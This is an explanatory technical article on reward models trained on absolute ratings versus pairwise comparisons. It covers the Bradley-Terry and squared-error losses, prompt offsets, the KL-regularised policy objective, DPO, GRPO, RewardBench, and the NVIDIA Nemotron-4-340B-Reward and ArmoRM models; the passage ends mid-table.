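# Reward models trained on absolute ratings, and the use of their scores to align language models

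## Ratings, comparisons and what a reward score means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt (the user's message and any earlier turns of the conversation) and a language model's response, and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to align language models, which means training models that have learned to predict text to behave as people want. People can't read and grade every response a language model produces during training, so developers collect human judgements on some thousands of responses, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human judgements for the rest.

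The language model being aligned is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that a policy $\pi$ gives to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Alignment usually starts from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. A frozen copy of this model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training penalises the policy for departing from it.

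Most human judgements of responses are absolute ratings or comparisons. An absolute rating scores one response on a fixed scale, often with five points. For example, annotators for HelpSteer2, the dataset used to train the reward model Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, rated helpfulness and four other attributes from 0 to 4. A comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt the annotator preferred. A regression reward model learns to predict ratings, and a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from comparisons. Both can use the same architecture, a language model whose last layer is replaced with a linear layer that turns the final token's internal representation into a score. They differ in their data and their loss, the quantity that training minimises.

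### Squared error and the average rating

Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score and $h$ for the rating a person gave. A regression reward model minimises the average squared error

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,y) - h)^2\big].$$

When raters judge several attributes, the model has one output per attribute, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) gives this loss for the model ArmoRM.

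When raters disagree, the loss determines which score is best, and for squared error it is the average rating. If the ratings of one response have mean $m$ and variance $v$, a score $s$ has an expected squared error of $(s-m)^2 + v$, which is smallest when $s = m$. Ratings of 4, 4 and 1 therefore give a target of 3. If half the raters give 4 and the other half give 0, the target is 2, the same as for a response that every rater gave a 2.

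Disagreement among raters pulls average ratings at the ends of the scale towards the middle. A response can average 4 only if every rater gives it 4, because no higher rating is available to offset a 3, and the same applies in reverse at 0. The model's own uncertainty adds to this effect. If raters give 4 to correct proofs and 1 to subtly wrong ones, and the network cannot tell the two apart, its best prediction for both is somewhere in between. Even a perfectly fitted regression model's scores will therefore spread less widely than the individual ratings, with smaller gaps between the scores of good and bad responses.

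### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Applied to responses, it gives the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training maximises the likelihood of the observed choices. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, this means minimising

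$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the annotator picks the response that looks better to them. The formula follows if the difference between the annotator's biases for the two responses has a logistic distribution. A Gaussian difference would give a slightly different curve, the one in Thurstone's 1927 model.

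Reward modelling is also very different from the sports leagues where the model is usually applied. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public arena for chatbots, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 comparisons for each model. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response. The scores are usable because one network produces all of them, so a comparison on one prompt also shifts the scores of similar responses to other prompts.

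If a share $p$ of raters prefers the first response, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a score gap of $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is zero for an even split. If the raters are unanimous, the loss has no finite optimum, because a wider gap always lowers it. Only the limits of the network and of the training run then stop the gap from growing. Squared error, by contrast, squeezes scores towards the middle of the scale.

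### Adding 5 to one prompt

Suppose two prompts have two responses each, rated 4 and 3 for the first prompt and 2 and 1 for the second, and a reward model reproduces these ratings exactly. Adding 5 to both scores for the first prompt changes them to 9 and 8.

| Prompt | Rating | Original score | Score after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| First | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 2 |
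| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the gap between the two scores for each prompt. That gap is 1 for both prompts before and after the change, so each pair still contributes $-\log\sigma(1)$, about 0.313. The regression loss rises from 0 to 12.5 because two of the four responses now have a squared error of 25.

The 5 is a prompt offset, the same amount added to the score of every response to one prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt, and state that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. No number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can distinguish such functions.

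*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits the regression loss into two terms, one of which has no counterpart in the Bradley-Terry loss. For a group of responses to one prompt, the average squared error equals the variance of the errors within the group plus the squared difference between the group's mean score and its mean rating. The Bradley-Terry loss lacks the second term. In the example, both errors on the first prompt are 5, so the variance is zero and the second term is 25.

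Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *HelpSteer2* that with a Bradley-Terry model, a score of 4 on one prompt need not mark a better response than a score of 2 on another, whereas with their regression model it does. The first claim follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. The second holds only if raters use the scale in the same way for different prompts, such as a limerick and a tax question, and the network predicts the level of scores accurately for prompts outside its training data. The regression loss rewards both the right order and the right level, but a trained model may still get the level wrong. A Bradley-Terry model's offsets between prompts are not arbitrary in practice, because a single network with shared weights produces them, and they may track quality to some degree. *Poolwise* tests how far each kind of score carries over between prompts.

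The Bradley-Terry loss leaves each prompt's offset undetermined because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, though the formula does not require this. If they also compared answers to different prompts, their choices would fix the offsets relative to one another, leaving one undetermined constant for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in comparing only within a prompt and argue on theoretical grounds for comparisons across prompts. Such comparisons remain uncommon, and annotators might find them odd.

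### What a gap of 1 means

In a regression reward model, a gap of 1 between two scores is one point on the raters' scale. In a Bradley-Terry model, it means that raters should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time, since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88 percent and a gap of 3 to 95 percent. Both losses therefore fix the unit of the scores, and doubling every score would make a well-fitted model of either kind worse. Only squared error also fixes the zero, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged.

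Unlike a difference in ratings, a gap between Bradley-Terry scores reflects how much raters agree on which response is better, which only sometimes matches the size of the improvement. A single misspelt word may lower a response's rating only slightly on a scale from 0 to 4, yet nearly every rater will choose an otherwise identical response without the error, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices will give the two widely separated scores. Two essays in very different styles may each have passionate admirers and split the raters evenly, which leaves a gap near zero.

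Published reward models score responses on different scales. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying the internals of reward models, measured the average score gap between paired responses for two of them. The averages were 4 to 10 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which was trained on comparisons, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, which combines predicted ratings into one score. Interpreted as Bradley-Terry gaps, Skywork's averages would mean near-certainty about every pair. ArmoRM's gaps are clearly not points on a five-point rating scale, even though the model was trained on ratings. Swapping one model for the other in a training run changes the size of the reward about a hundredfold.

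### From scores to a policy

Whether that matters depends on the training objective. The standard one is the KL-regularised objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

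This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, collect the terms of the objective for one prompt. They come to $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

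Now add 5 to every score for one prompt. Each exponential grows by the factor $e^{5/\beta}$, $Z(x)$ grows by the same factor, and the two cancel. A prompt offset has no effect on the optimal policy. The same cancellation shows in the ratio of two responses,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right),$$

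where $Z(x)$ has dropped out as well. That is convenient, since nobody can sum over every possible response. A method that learns from one response at a time has no second response to cancel $Z(x)$ against, and Quantile Reward Policy Optimization is an attempt to deal with exactly that.

The scale of the scores affects the trained policy. The solution depends on scores only through the ratio of the gap to $\beta$, so multiplying all scores by 100 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 100. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and $\beta$ is 0.1, a gap of 1 makes the higher-scoring response about 22,000 times as likely as the other. A gap of 0.05, typical of ArmoRM, makes it 1.65 times as likely, a split of 62 to 38. Rater disagreement shrinks the gaps between regression scores, which leaves the policy closer to where it started if $\beta$ is unchanged.

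### Ranking, selecting and rewarding

The properties a reward score needs depend on how developers use it. The least demanding use is ranking responses to one prompt, for instance to show a user the best of sixteen. The relevant measure for this use is within-prompt accuracy, which is how often a model ranks two responses to the same prompt as the raters did. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model is unnecessary because any reward that preserves the true order of responses is enough. This argument holds for picking the best of several responses, but not for the KL-regularised solution above, where stretching some of the gaps between scores changes the policy even if the order stays the same.

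Pooled selection means keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool that spans many prompts, as developers do when they filter a training set. Here, adding an offset to one prompt's scores can change which responses are kept. In the example, keeping the top two of the four responses selects those with ratings 4 and 3. If we add 5 to both scores for the second prompt, the top two become the responses with ratings 2 and 1, although the order within each prompt has not changed.

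A score can also be used as the size of the reward in training. The differences between scores and the unit they are measured in then affect the result, but adding the same constant to every score does not, at least when the training objective is solved exactly.

| Change to the scores | Ranking within a prompt | Pooled selection | Optimal policy at fixed β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a constant to one prompt | Same | Can change | Same |
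| Double every score | Same | Same | Changes |
| Double the scores for one prompt | Same | Can change | Changes |

In theory, regression models have the advantage of a fixed zero, which matters for pooled selection. When a policy is trained under the KL-regularised objective, the fixed zero does not affect the exact solution. The gaps between scores do, so they need to be the right size.

### Training on pairs and training on scores

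Preference conversion means turning scores into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response and training only on those pairs. This makes ratings usable by any method built for comparisons, but it loses information. Wang and colleagues note in the ArmoRM paper that a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Ties yield no label, although a rater can give two responses a 3 and still like one of them better, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

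Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is the best-known method for such pairs. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards, which expresses the reward through the policy: $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

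Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. It does not require a separate reward model or sampling from the policy, but developers who already have a reward model can use it to choose the pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Reinforcement learning methods use the numerical values of the scores. REINFORCE (1992) samples responses from the policy and subtracts a baseline from each score. It then raises the probability of responses that scored above the baseline and lowers the probability of those that scored below it, in proportion to the difference. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually has a second network, the value function, that predicts the baseline. PPO also limits each update by removing any incentive to push the ratio between a new and an old probability outside a narrow band around 1 (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal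 Policy Optimization Algorithms*).

Offsets matter again with these methods, but less. If the baseline is one number for all prompts, adding 5 to every score on one prompt pushes up the probability of every response the policy samples for it, good or bad. These pushes would cancel over infinitely many samples, because probabilities must sum to one, but a real batch has only a handful, so they add noise. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work normalised rewards to an average of zero on every prompt to reduce this noise.

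Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) builds in that normalisation. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced the method, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) summarises its rule. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt. Each response's advantage, the number that decides how strongly to reinforce it, is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit. With two responses, scores of 4 and 3 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do scores of 4 and 0, so GRPO with a group of two discards as much information as preference conversion does. Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of the scores but not its absolute size.

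### RewardBench and its two overall scores

Most published comparisons between reward models from 2024 rely on RewardBench, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Where possible, there is a verifiable reason for the choice, such as a bug in the rejected code. The reward model scores the two responses separately and is correct if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

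The core of the benchmark has 2,985 trios in four sections:

- Chat (358 trios) pairs clearly better with clearly worse answers to ordinary requests.
- Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and rejected responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) checks for refusals of dangerous requests, and also for answers to harmless requests that merely contain alarming words.
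- Reasoning (1,431) covers mathematics and code.

A fifth section, Prior Sets, contains about 17,000 comparisons from the test sets of older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues give it half the weight of the others because it is noisy and lacks clearly defined tasks.

A model can have two overall scores, depending on whether the fifth section, Prior Sets, is included. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores 95.8, 87.1, 91.5 and 93.7 on the core sections, and Wang and colleagues report the average, 92.0, in *HelpSteer2*. It scores only 67.4 on Prior Sets, and including that section at half weight lowers its overall score to 89.3. ArmoRM's two overall scores are 90.8 and 89.0, so including Prior Sets reduces Nemotron's lead from 1.2 points to 0.3. *HelpSteer2* leaves Prior Sets out of its headline figure and attributes the model's weak result there to the fact that many rival models had probably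 trained on the matching training data. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the developers whose model benefits from the omission.

RewardBench has since become too easy to separate strong models well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor built from new human prompts, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Both benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so neither measures how well a regression model puts responses to different prompts on a common scale.

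## Nemotron-4-340B-Reward: regression on human ratings

In June 2024, NVIDIA released Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a regression reward model with 340 billion parameters that predicts five ratings for each response. NVIDIA also published the ratings used to train it, the annotation guidelines and the training settings, so it is easier to see how human judgements became reward scores than for most models of that time.

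### HelpSteer and its single ratings

The method goes back to an earlier dataset, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) present in *HelpSteer*. They collected 10,459 prompts, many of which ask for a summary or rewrite of a supplied document, and used an NVIDIA model to generate four responses to each. About 200 annotators in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

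Annotators rated each response independently of the others to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues preferred this to comparisons partly because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of responses. Comparing every pair takes 6 judgements for four responses and 45 for ten, while rating each response takes 4 and 10. However, only one annotator rated each response, so although reviewers checked the annotations, there was no second rating to average out a mistake or unusual taste.

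### Collecting HelpSteer2

For HelpSteer2, the 2024 successor to HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues drew more than 95 percent of the prompts from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users shared their conversations. They removed non-English prompts and those containing code, which their annotators could not be expected to judge. They grouped the rest into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them, and gave double weight to the most complex prompts. About 29 percent of the samples are multi-turn conversations.

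Each prompt has two responses from different sources. NVIDIA models from three generations and of very different sizes wrote 86 percent of the responses, the open model Mixtral wrote 8 percent, and people wrote 6 percent. The responses vary more in quality than those in HelpSteer, which all came from a single model. The standard deviation of helpfulness is 1.27, compared with 0.98 in HelpSteer, while the average is nearly the same.

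Annotators rated the same five attributes as before:

- Helpfulness is the overall quality of the response, judged by what the user wanted.
- Correctness covers both factual accuracy and completeness.
- Coherence is clarity and consistency, without contradictions or repetition.
- Complexity runs from language a child could follow (0) to that of an expert (4).
- Verbosity runs from the bare minimum (0) to long and wordy (4), relative to what the prompt calls for.

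A high rating is good for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but complexity and verbosity only describe style. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph on a pop song contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for each of the first three attributes and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A full sentence with the same answer is equally correct, but it gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity.

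About 1,000 annotators took part, and they rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. According to Wang and colleagues, this improves calibration, because an annotator who finds one response much better can make sure that the ratings reflect the difference. It also makes the ratings slightly less absolute, because a response's rating can depend partly on the response it is paired with. For example, someone who has just read a terrible answer may rate a mediocre one generously.

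At least three people rated every response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2, two more people rated it, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most closely. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so about one in five needed the extra two. Scale AI also removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others. NVIDIA then dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than 2, which removed another 10 percent of the samples. In total, the filtering removed about half of all annotations and left 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

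### Agreement between annotators

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. For two annotators,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of responses that the first annotator rated $i$ and the second rated $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share one would expect if each annotator used every rating as often as before, but without any connection to the other's ratings. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Squaring the difference makes a disagreement between 0 and 4 count sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

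For helpfulness, kappa was 0.465 in the first round of collection. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified the guidelines and tightened quality control, and to 0.791 after the final filtering. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27, two unrelated ratings differ by about 1.8 points on the scale (root mean square). The difference is roughly 1.3 points at a kappa of 0.465 and 0.8 points at 0.791.

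Part of this improvement comes from selection. Keeping the three closest of five ratings raises kappa even if nobody rates more carefully, and so does deleting the responses that people disagree about most. The rise from 0.706 to 0.791 comes entirely from selection. Some of the deleted disagreements were surely careless errors, but others must have been real differences in taste, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in explaining why they did not set a stricter threshold. The reward model therefore gets little training on responses that people disagree about.

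Annotators agreed much less about the other attributes, except correctness, for which final agreement was 0.793. Final agreement was about 0.43 for both coherence and complexity and 0.548 for verbosity, so the model learns verbosity from noisier labels than it does helpfulness.

### The network and its training

The reward model starts from Nemotron-4-340B-Base, a language model that NVIDIA trained on 9 trillion tokens of text and code. The linear layer that turns the final token's representation into scores has five outputs, one per attribute. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) lists the representation's size as 18,432 numbers, so the new layer has only about 92,000 weights. Almost all of the reward model's information about language and facts comes from the base model.

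The loss is the squared error between the predicted and the human ratings. Wang and colleagues trained for two passes through the data (epochs), with 128 samples per update. If each response counts as one sample, that is about 320 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was $7 \times 10^{-7}$ for the 340B model. They also trained a smaller reward model on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. They chose each rate from five candidates and kept the version of each model with the lowest error on the 5 percent of the data held back for validation. Training the 340B model took the equivalent of 256 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, and training the 70B model took 64.

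The released model returns nine numbers. According to NVIDIA's model card, *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, the first four exist only for compatibility with an older model, and users should ignore them.

### Five ratings, one score

Ranking responses, or rewarding a policy, requires a single number. When Wang and colleagues use their reward model to align language models, they combine three of the five predictions into what they call a goodness score:

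$$g = 0.65\,h_{\text{helpfulness}} + 0.8\,h_{\text{correctness}} + 0.45\,h_{\text{coherence}}.$$

These weights were reported for the Llama 3 70B reward model, not Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. They were chosen because they best separated the chosen from the rejected responses in RewardBench.

A second example from the annotation guidelines shows the arithmetic. A user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One response lists about twenty sensible measures but breaks off mid-word, and its ratings are 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 4 for coherence. If the model predicted exactly these ratings, the goodness score would be $0.65 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 3 + 0.45 \times 4 = 6.15$. The other response blames eczema on a tainted soul, and its ratings of 1, 0 and 3 would give a score of 2.00.

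The weights add up to 1.9, so the goodness score runs from 0 to 7.6, and a response that is one point better on the raters' scale for all three attributes scores 1.9 higher. Anyone who uses the score as a reward therefore has to choose β to suit the larger scale or rescale the score first.

For the RewardBench results, Wang and colleagues weighted all five attributes. The 70B model's weights are 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The 340B model's weights, in the same order, are 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. NVIDIA recommends these weights to users who want a single score, in the 340B model's card and in the 70B model's card, *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*. The table applies the two sets of weights for the 70B model to the ratings from the guidelines.

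| Response | Five ratings | Goodness score | Five-attribute score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song, "No" | 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 7.60 | 7.60 |
| Song, full sentence | 3, 4, 4, 1, 2 | 6.95 | 6.70 |
| Eczema, long list | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 6.15 | 6.75 |
| Eczema, tainted soul | 1, 0, 3, 2, 1 | 2.00 | 2.70 |

Both scores rank the responses to each prompt in the same order. Between prompts, the long eczema list overtakes the full-sentence answer about the song, because it gains more from its complexity than it loses from its verbosity. Even with a perfect regression model, a developer who selects from pooled responses must still decide how to weight the attributes, and that choice changes which responses are kept.

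Wang and colleagues chose the five weights by searching in steps of 0.01 for the combination that scored highest on RewardBench, the benchmark they then reported results on. This tuning on the test set makes the reported score somewhat too high. The effect is small, at least for the 340B model, which scores only 1.0 point lower when the helpfulness prediction is used alone.

### RewardBench in June 2024

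On 12 June 2024, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward ranked first on the core sections of RewardBench with a score of 92.0, ahead of ArmoRM and a Cohere model that scored 89.5. It beat ArmoRM only on Chat Hard, by 10.3 points. ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, scored higher on the other three sections. Wang and colleagues attribute the Chat Hard result to their data, which mostly trains a model to tell good responses from excellent ones.

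By 1 October, at least four models had passed Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's record of 92.0, according to the leaderboard in NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*. The model of that name led with 94.1, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which is less than a tenth the size of the 340B model, scored 93.8. NVIDIA has since withdrawn support for its hosted version of the 340B model, which its *nemotron-4-340b-reward* page lists as deprecated. NVIDIA's later dataset, HelpSteer3, includes 40,476 samples in which annotators scored how much better one response was than another.

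The more lasting result is probably a comparison of datasets. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B separately on HelpSteer2, HelpSteer and two older public datasets: Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote and rated, and HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
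| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

HelpSteer2 is the smallest of the four datasets, but the model trained on it scores almost 10 points higher than the next best. In these results, the choice of data matters far more than the size of the network. Switching from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2 with the same base model adds 22.7 points, compared with 3.2 points for going from 70 to 340 billion parameters with the same data.

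The last comparison is the most informative because both datasets contain ratings of the same five attributes. HelpSteer has more rated responses, so quantity cannot explain the gap. HelpSteer2's extra annotators may explain some of it, since Wang and colleagues say that agreement between annotators proved crucial in their early experiments. But HelpSteer2 also has more conversational prompts, stronger and more varied responses, and annotators who saw both responses to a prompt. The HelpSteer model is close to guessing on Safety and Reasoning, perhaps as much because it was trained on many document summaries as because its labels were noisy. Isolating the value of agreement would require training on the same HelpSteer2 responses twice, once with a single rating per response and once with three.

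There are two smaller reasons for caution. The training settings were the ones that worked best for HelpSteer2, and other datasets might have scored higher with settings tuned to them. HH-RLHF also contains only comparisons, so its low score is weak evidence about whether ratings are a better kind of label. Neither reason seems likely to account for differences this large.

### Does predicting verbosity keep length out of the score?

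Longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a reward model can mistake length itself for quality. Wang and colleagues argue that models trained on comparisons are prone to this because the label records only which response won. In their view, a regression model that also has to predict verbosity can distinguish verbosity from quality. In the technical report, NVIDIA states as a finding that regression on several attributes is better at separating the two, but gives no experiment to support this.

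The loss doesn't guarantee this. The best prediction of helpfulness is still the average helpfulness rating, which adding a verbosity term to the loss doesn't change. If the network can't check whether an answer is correct, and longer answers in the training data are more often correct, then predicting higher helpfulness for longer answers lowers the loss, even with a separate output for verbosity. Learning to predict verbosity might still lead the network to a better internal representation of the text, but that has to be tested by experiment.

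Predicting verbosity separately lets developers subtract it from the score afterwards, as the weights of −0.33 and −0.4 do. But the 340B model reaches about 91 on RewardBench with helpfulness alone, so subtracting verbosity can account for at most about one of its 92.0 points. Complexity has a positive weight, so a response rated one point higher on both complexity and verbosity still gains 0.14 with the 340B weights and 0.15 with the 70B weights. The goodness score, the one used to align policies, has no verbosity term.

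The ratings themselves suggest a simpler reason why these models might be less prone to favor longer responses. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in both datasets, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
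| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The square of the correlation between two quantities is the share of the variance in one that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. In HelpSteer2, length explains less than 1 percent of the variance in helpfulness, while correctness explains 89 percent. The pattern is similar in HelpSteer, where Wang and colleagues found that correctness alone explains 72.7 percent of the variance in helpfulness and all four other attributes together explain 73.0 percent, so verbosity adds almost nothing to the prediction.

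A model trained on HelpSteer2 therefore has little basis for learning to treat length as quality. This would also be true of a regression model without a verbosity output, and probably of a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs made from the same ratings. The correlations are evidence that the data are fairly free of length bias, but not that regression removes it.

Even the first claim needs qualification, because these correlations pool all prompts. Extra length may help answers to open questions and hurt answers to yes-or-no questions, and these effects can cancel out. For a reward model that ranks responses to the same prompt, correlations within each prompt, or at least within each type of prompt, would be more informative.

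Testing the claim would require training a Bradley-Terry model and a regression model on the same responses, along with a regression model that has no verbosity output, and comparing all three on pairs where the worse response is longer. The original work did none of this, and the conference version of *HelpSteer2* leaves Bradley-Terry models to future work. *HelpSteer2-Preference* later collected comparisons for the HelpSteer2 responses, and it states that evidence was lacking that either approach was better on matched data.

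*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to an outside test. For most of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response to each prompt, so that the writer's general style would not reveal which response was correct. Each response has a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. A reward model has to prefer the correct response in all nine combinations, including those where the incorrect one is longer and better formatted. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, an 8B reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence, 4.47 to the same sentence with one crucial word wrong, and 4.66 to the wrong sentence with an extra clause.

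Nemotron-4-340B-Reward averaged 69.5 percent on this benchmark, where guessing gives 50. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model trained on comparisons, averaged 70.1. If predicting verbosity strongly protected a model from being misled by length, the larger model should have scored higher, although the two models also differ in their training data. The average also mixes pairs where style misleads with pairs where it helps. Liu and colleagues describe comparing the outputs of multi-attribute models element by element, so the negative weight on verbosity may not have affected Nemotron's result.

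## ArmoRM: nineteen ratings combined into one score

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward predicts five ratings and leaves developers to weight them. ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) predicts 19 ratings and uses a second network to set their weights for each prompt. Wang and colleagues, a university group unrelated to the NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer, released it in May 2024.

ArmoRM was designed mainly to be interpretable. From a single score, a developer can't tell whether a response scored well because it was helpful or because it was long. In the paper's example, if the score could be split into 40 percent helpfulness and 60 percent length, the developer could see the bias toward length and remove that part.

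### Nineteen regressions on frozen features

ArmoRM starts from a model trained on comparisons. In a blog post, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) identify it as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They kept its backbone, meaning everything except the final scoring layer. The backbone turns a prompt and a response into a vector of 4,096 numbers, $f(x,y)$, which are called features. On top of it they placed a new linear layer with one row of weights, $w_i$, for each rating to be predicted, or objective:

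$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^\top f(x,y), \qquad i = 1,\dots,19.$$

The general formula in the paper trains the backbone as well, but in practice Wang and colleagues froze it and fitted only the new layer. Each row then has its own least-squares problem,

$$\min_{w_i} \sum_{(x,y,h_i)\in D_i} \big(w_i^\top f(x,y) - h_i\big)^2,$$

where $D_i$ contains the responses that have a rating $h_i$ for that objective. The layer has only 77,824 weights. Once the features were saved, an ordinary processor could do the fitting.

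Because the backbone is frozen, the objectives can't influence one another. In Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the errors on all five attributes adjust the same network, so learning to predict verbosity might improve the features used for helpfulness. In ArmoRM, the helpfulness row would be the same if nobody had rated verbosity. The ratings also can't change the features, so if the Bradley-Terry model's features don't separate a correct proof from a subtly wrong one, a linear layer on top of them won't either.

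### UltraFeedback and the other sources of ratings

The ratings come from eight datasets, with about 585,000 rated responses in total.

| Dataset | Responses | Objectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
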